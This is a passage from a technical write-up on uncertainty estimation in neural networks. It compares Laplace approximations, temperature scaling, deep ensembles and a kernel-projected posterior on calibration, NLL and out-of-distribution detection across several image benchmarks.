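The best temperature of 1.38 corresponds to a variance of 2.3. Some precision between 4.9 and 10,000 should give a typical variance near 2.3 and a better NLL than the MAP network's, unless the variance was very uneven across inputs or classes. In the earlier CIFAR-100 experiment with a ResNet-50, last-layer Laplace improved the NLL of an over-confident network. The search needs repeating with curvature from all the training data before anyone relies on its outcome.

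A linearised approximation over all layers did have a useful intermediate setting. It kept only 30 weight directions, and David multiplied its variance by a factor between 0 and 1, chosen by validation NLL. The best factor was 0.03 for four networks and 0.1 for the fifth, so the original variance was roughly 10 to 33 times too large for valid images, even though the 30 directions captured only about 6% of the predictive variance of the full approximation. After rescaling, the NLL was better than the MAP network's but the AUROC wasn't, so a variance small enough for valid images no longer helped to detect house numbers.

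Tubular low-rank Laplace, David's own method, builds a path of 40 points that starts at the MAP estimate and is meant to keep the training loss low. It then draws 25 networks by picking random points on the path and adding Gaussian noise in the 30 directions of highest measured curvature. It runs these networks without linearising them and chooses the size of the noise using validation NLL. Its ECE was lower than that of the temperature-scaled MAP network in all five runs, but its NLL was only 0.009 lower. Adding noise only around the MAP estimate gave most of the benefit. On ImageNet, temperature scaling gave lower NLL and ECE than the tubular method.

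### Corrupted images and toy data

David's corruption test applied 19 kinds of image damage at five severities to the CIFAR-100 test set and averaged the results over three networks. The settings came from clean validation images. The test did not include last-layer Laplace.

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 0.471 | 2.776 | 0.234 |
| MAP with temperature | 0.471 | 2.390 | 0.118 |
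| Tubular low-rank Laplace | 0.473 | 2.464 | 0.118 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 0.509 | 2.292 | 0.114 |

The ensemble was best on every measure, but much of its lead in NLL may come from higher accuracy. A single temperature did about as well as the tubular method, whose ECE was lower at the lowest severity (0.047 against 0.057) but higher at the highest severity (0.209 against 0.196). The ECE is again unsigned, so it does not distinguish over-confidence from under-confidence. The errors are most likely over-confidence, since the settings suited clean images and accuracy then fell to about 31%. If so, the tubular method's variance did not grow enough as the images got worse.

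Two toy problems in the same paper show how much the choice of test points matters. Both used linearised Laplace over all weights, with the full GGN and a prior chosen by marginal likelihood. In the first, the networks learned a noisy sine wave on inputs from −3 to 3 and were tested from −6 to 6, so half of the test range lay outside the data. The MAP network's 95% intervals covered 74% of the test values, and its NLL was 1.14. Linearised Laplace raised the coverage to 97% and lowered the NLL to 0.39.

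The second problem was two moons, with test points drawn from the same source as the training data. Here the added variance did harm:

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 0.910 | 0.230 | 0.022 |
| Linearised Laplace | 0.905 | 0.434 | 0.232 |
| Linearised Laplace, variance divided by 400 | 0.910 | 0.229 | 0.021 |

The error rate was under 10%, so at least 0.136 of the ECE of 0.232 must come from under-confidence. After David tuned the scale of the variance on separate runs, linearised Laplace gave practically the same results as the MAP network. On the sine wave, it still did better than the other methods after similar tuning. A benchmark of only familiar inputs can at best show that the variance does no harm, unless the MAP network was already over-confident.

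### The ImageNet benchmark

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, compared 18 methods on ImageNet and 19 on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet models all started from the same pretrained ResNet-50, and each method was run with five random seeds. The plain network reached an accuracy of 0.785. They chose the prior for last-layer Laplace by cross-validation, which David did not.

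In the paper's experiments, last-layer Laplace was no better than the plain network at ranking its correct predictions above its mistakes, but its ECE was far lower. The same was true of temperature scaling. Both methods fit their settings on held-out data, which most of the others don't, so the comparison was not quite even. The paper plots ECE without a sign, so the remaining error could be overconfidence or under-confidence.

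The out-of-distribution inputs were ImageNet photographs corrupted at the second of five severities, which reduced accuracy by 27%. A method based on Mahalanobis distance (how far an image's features lie from the average of the nearest class) had the best AUROC, but it had been trained on images corrupted at that same severity. At severity three, deep ensembles overtook it, and at severities four and five it did worse than the plain network. The same difficulty arises with context points that resemble the test data.

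Results on CIFAR-10 did not reliably predict results on ImageNet. The rank correlation between how methods placed on the two datasets was 0.61 for ECE and 0.37 for out-of-distribution AUROC. As image corruption increased, calibration worsened quickly on CIFAR-10, but ECE stayed fairly steady on ImageNet. These differences are a reason for caution about the many Laplace results on MNIST and CIFAR-10, including those for FSP-Laplace, VaLLA and FMGP.

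Mucsányi and colleagues also split the entropy on CIFAR-10 test images into label noise and disagreement between sampled networks, and repeated this with less training data:

| Training data used | Laplace, label noise | Laplace, disagreement | Ensemble, label noise | Ensemble, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.272 | 0.181 | 0.235 | 0.161 |
| 100% | 0.107 | 0.070 | 0.084 | 0.037 |

With ten times as much data, disagreement fell by a factor of 4.4 in the ensemble but only 2.6 in the Laplace approximation. On the full dataset, Laplace had nearly twice as much disagreement on valid images. Vanishing curvature at confident training points would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove under-confidence, which also depends on how confident the original network was.

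### Removing the variance on the training data

The kernel-projected posterior removes this source of under-confidence. It gives unit variance to every weight direction that leaves the linearised outputs on the training data unchanged, and no variance to directions orthogonal to these. A training point with $p = 0.999$ therefore constrains the weights as firmly as one with $p = 0.5$, and all training points keep their MAP predictions. A valid test input gets variance only from the part of its Jacobian outside the span of the training Jacobians. If its Jacobian has length 2 and 99% of the squared length lies in that span, its logit variance is 0.04. An unfamiliar input whose Jacobian has the same length but only half of its squared length in the span has a variance of 2.

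On valid images, the method barely differs from the MAP network. The table also includes a looser version that keeps only the loss on each training example fixed, so the weights can vary in more directions.

| Data | Method | Confidence | Accuracy | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | MAP | 0.981 | 0.977 | +0.004 |
| MNIST | Projected | 0.981 | 0.977 | +0.004 |
| MNIST | Projected, looser version | 0.813 | 0.949 | −0.136 |
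| CIFAR-10 | MAP | 0.952 | 0.894 | +0.058 |
| CIFAR-10 | Projected | 0.952 | 0.894 | +0.058 |
| CIFAR-10 | Projected, looser version | 0.701 | 0.855 | −0.154 |

The strict version adds no under-confidence but leaves the over-confidence on CIFAR-10 in place. The looser version is badly under-confident on both datasets.

A memory-saving version of the method detects unfamiliar images by using the variance as the score. With memory for only three copies of the weights, it separated CIFAR-10 images from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.67 for low-rank linearised Laplace and 0.46 for an ensemble. On a small network trained on MNIST, its AUROC against pictures of clothing was 0.26, much worse than chance, while the ensemble reached 0.94. Protecting the training data therefore doesn't guarantee that unfamiliar inputs get more variance than valid ones.

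### Why ensembles can be under-confident too

An ensemble's confidence is the largest of its averaged probabilities, which can never exceed the average of its members' confidences:

$$\max_c \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{m,c} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \max_c p_{m,c}$$

Here $p_{m,c}$ is the probability that member $m$ gives to class $c$. If the members are calibrated, their average confidence over a test set equals their average accuracy. It follows that

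$$\text{ensemble gap} \;\le\; \text{average member accuracy} - \text{ensemble accuracy}$$

Ensembles are usually more accurate than their members, so the right-hand side is negative and the ensemble is under-confident.

For example, suppose an ensemble has three two-class members that always have a confidence of 0.8, are right 80% of the time and make independent errors. All three agree on 52% of inputs, where the ensemble's confidence is 0.8 but its accuracy is 98%. On the other inputs, two members outvote the third, and the ensemble's confidence is 0.6 but its accuracy is 80%. Overall, its mean confidence is 0.70 and its accuracy is 0.90, a gap of −0.19 before rounding. Real networks tend to fail on the same images, so the effect is smaller. In David's experiment, single networks were right 74.3% of the time and the ensemble 77.9%. If the members had been calibrated at that accuracy, the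 ensemble's mean confidence would have been at least 0.036 below its accuracy.

The actual ensemble had an ECE of only 0.017 because its members were over-confident and averaging offset most of that. If each member had been calibrated first, there would have been no over-confidence for averaging to offset, so it is better to fit the temperature to the averaged probabilities. The newer image models that Hekler and colleagues found to be under-confident are less suited to ensembling, because averaging them can only lower their confidence further.

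### Several solutions or one

Linearised Laplace gets its spread from a Gaussian around one solution, while an ensemble gets it from disagreement between its members. A training point that the network classifies confidently adds almost no curvature, so linearised Laplace may leave a large variance there. Training an ensemble pushes every member towards the correct label at that point, so the members agree even though the curvature is tiny. This protects ensembles against under-confidence on familiar inputs. Away from the data, nothing forces the members to disagree, and if they all make the same mistake, the ensemble is confidently wrong.

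Gillis and Trappenberg conclude that methods covering several separate low-loss regions consistently give the strongest uncertainty estimates, though they usually need the most computation. But a greater spread isn't always better. David fine-tuned a CIFAR-100 network on a small amount of CIFAR-10 data and compared the tubular method with and without its path. Adding the path roughly tripled the variance of the predicted probabilities, from 0.0008 to 0.0023, but hardly changed the NLL, which went from 0.649 to 0.647.

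A mixture of Laplace approximations, with a Gaussian around each ensemble member, combines the two approaches. If member $m$ has a logit of $z_m$ with variance $v_m$, the total logit variance is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} v_m + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (z_m-\bar z)^2$$

where $\bar z$ is the average logit. Suppose five members have two-class logits of 4, 5, 3, 4 and −1. Their disagreement contributes a variance of 4.4, and the ensemble's confidence is 0.84. If each member also has a Laplace variance of 4, the total is 8.4 and the confidence falls to 0.80.

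The difference is greatest where the members agree. If all five had a logit of 10, the ensemble's confidence would be 0.99995, while a Laplace variance of 100 on each member would lower it to 0.83. This fits the low confidence on house numbers that Eschenhagen and colleagues measured for the mixture. But both disagreement between members and the Laplace variance also lower confidence on valid inputs, so a mixture needs a temperature fitted after all the averaging even more than an ensemble does.

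### Which uses need probabilities and which need a ranking

Decisions that weigh one kind of error against another need calibrated probabilities. If missing a disease is nine times as bad as ordering a needless follow-up test, a clinic should order the test whenever the probability of disease is above 0.1. Suppose a calibrated network gives a healthy-looking scan a probability of 0.03, so no test is needed. A logit variance of 8 raises the probability to 0.15, and the clinic would test patients it should have sent home. Fixed rules such as "accept the prediction if confidence is above 0.9" also fail, because an under-confident model sends too many ordinary cases to a human.

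A ranking is enough when the number of cases to select is fixed in advance. A team that can inspect 100 unusual images a day only needs the 100 highest scores, whatever their scale. An alarm can also work with uncalibrated scores if its threshold is set from valid data, for example at the 95th percentile of scores on valid images. The threshold has to be reset whenever the prior precision or the temperature changes.

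Abstaining on the most uncertain inputs also requires ranking inputs by uncertainty, and extra variance rarely improves that ranking. Mucsányi and colleagues found that only a few methods beat the plain network at abstention on ImageNet.

Choosing which images to label also needs only a ranking, but the score should reflect missing knowledge, not label noise. Entropy mixes the two, and splitting it didn't help much in the ImageNet benchmark. For all twelve methods that allow the split, the two parts had a rank correlation of at least 0.78, so the images with high disagreement were mostly those with high label noise. The plain network's uncertainty and the Mahalanobis score had a correlation of only 0.15. Mucsányi and colleagues therefore suggest using a separate score for each purpose.
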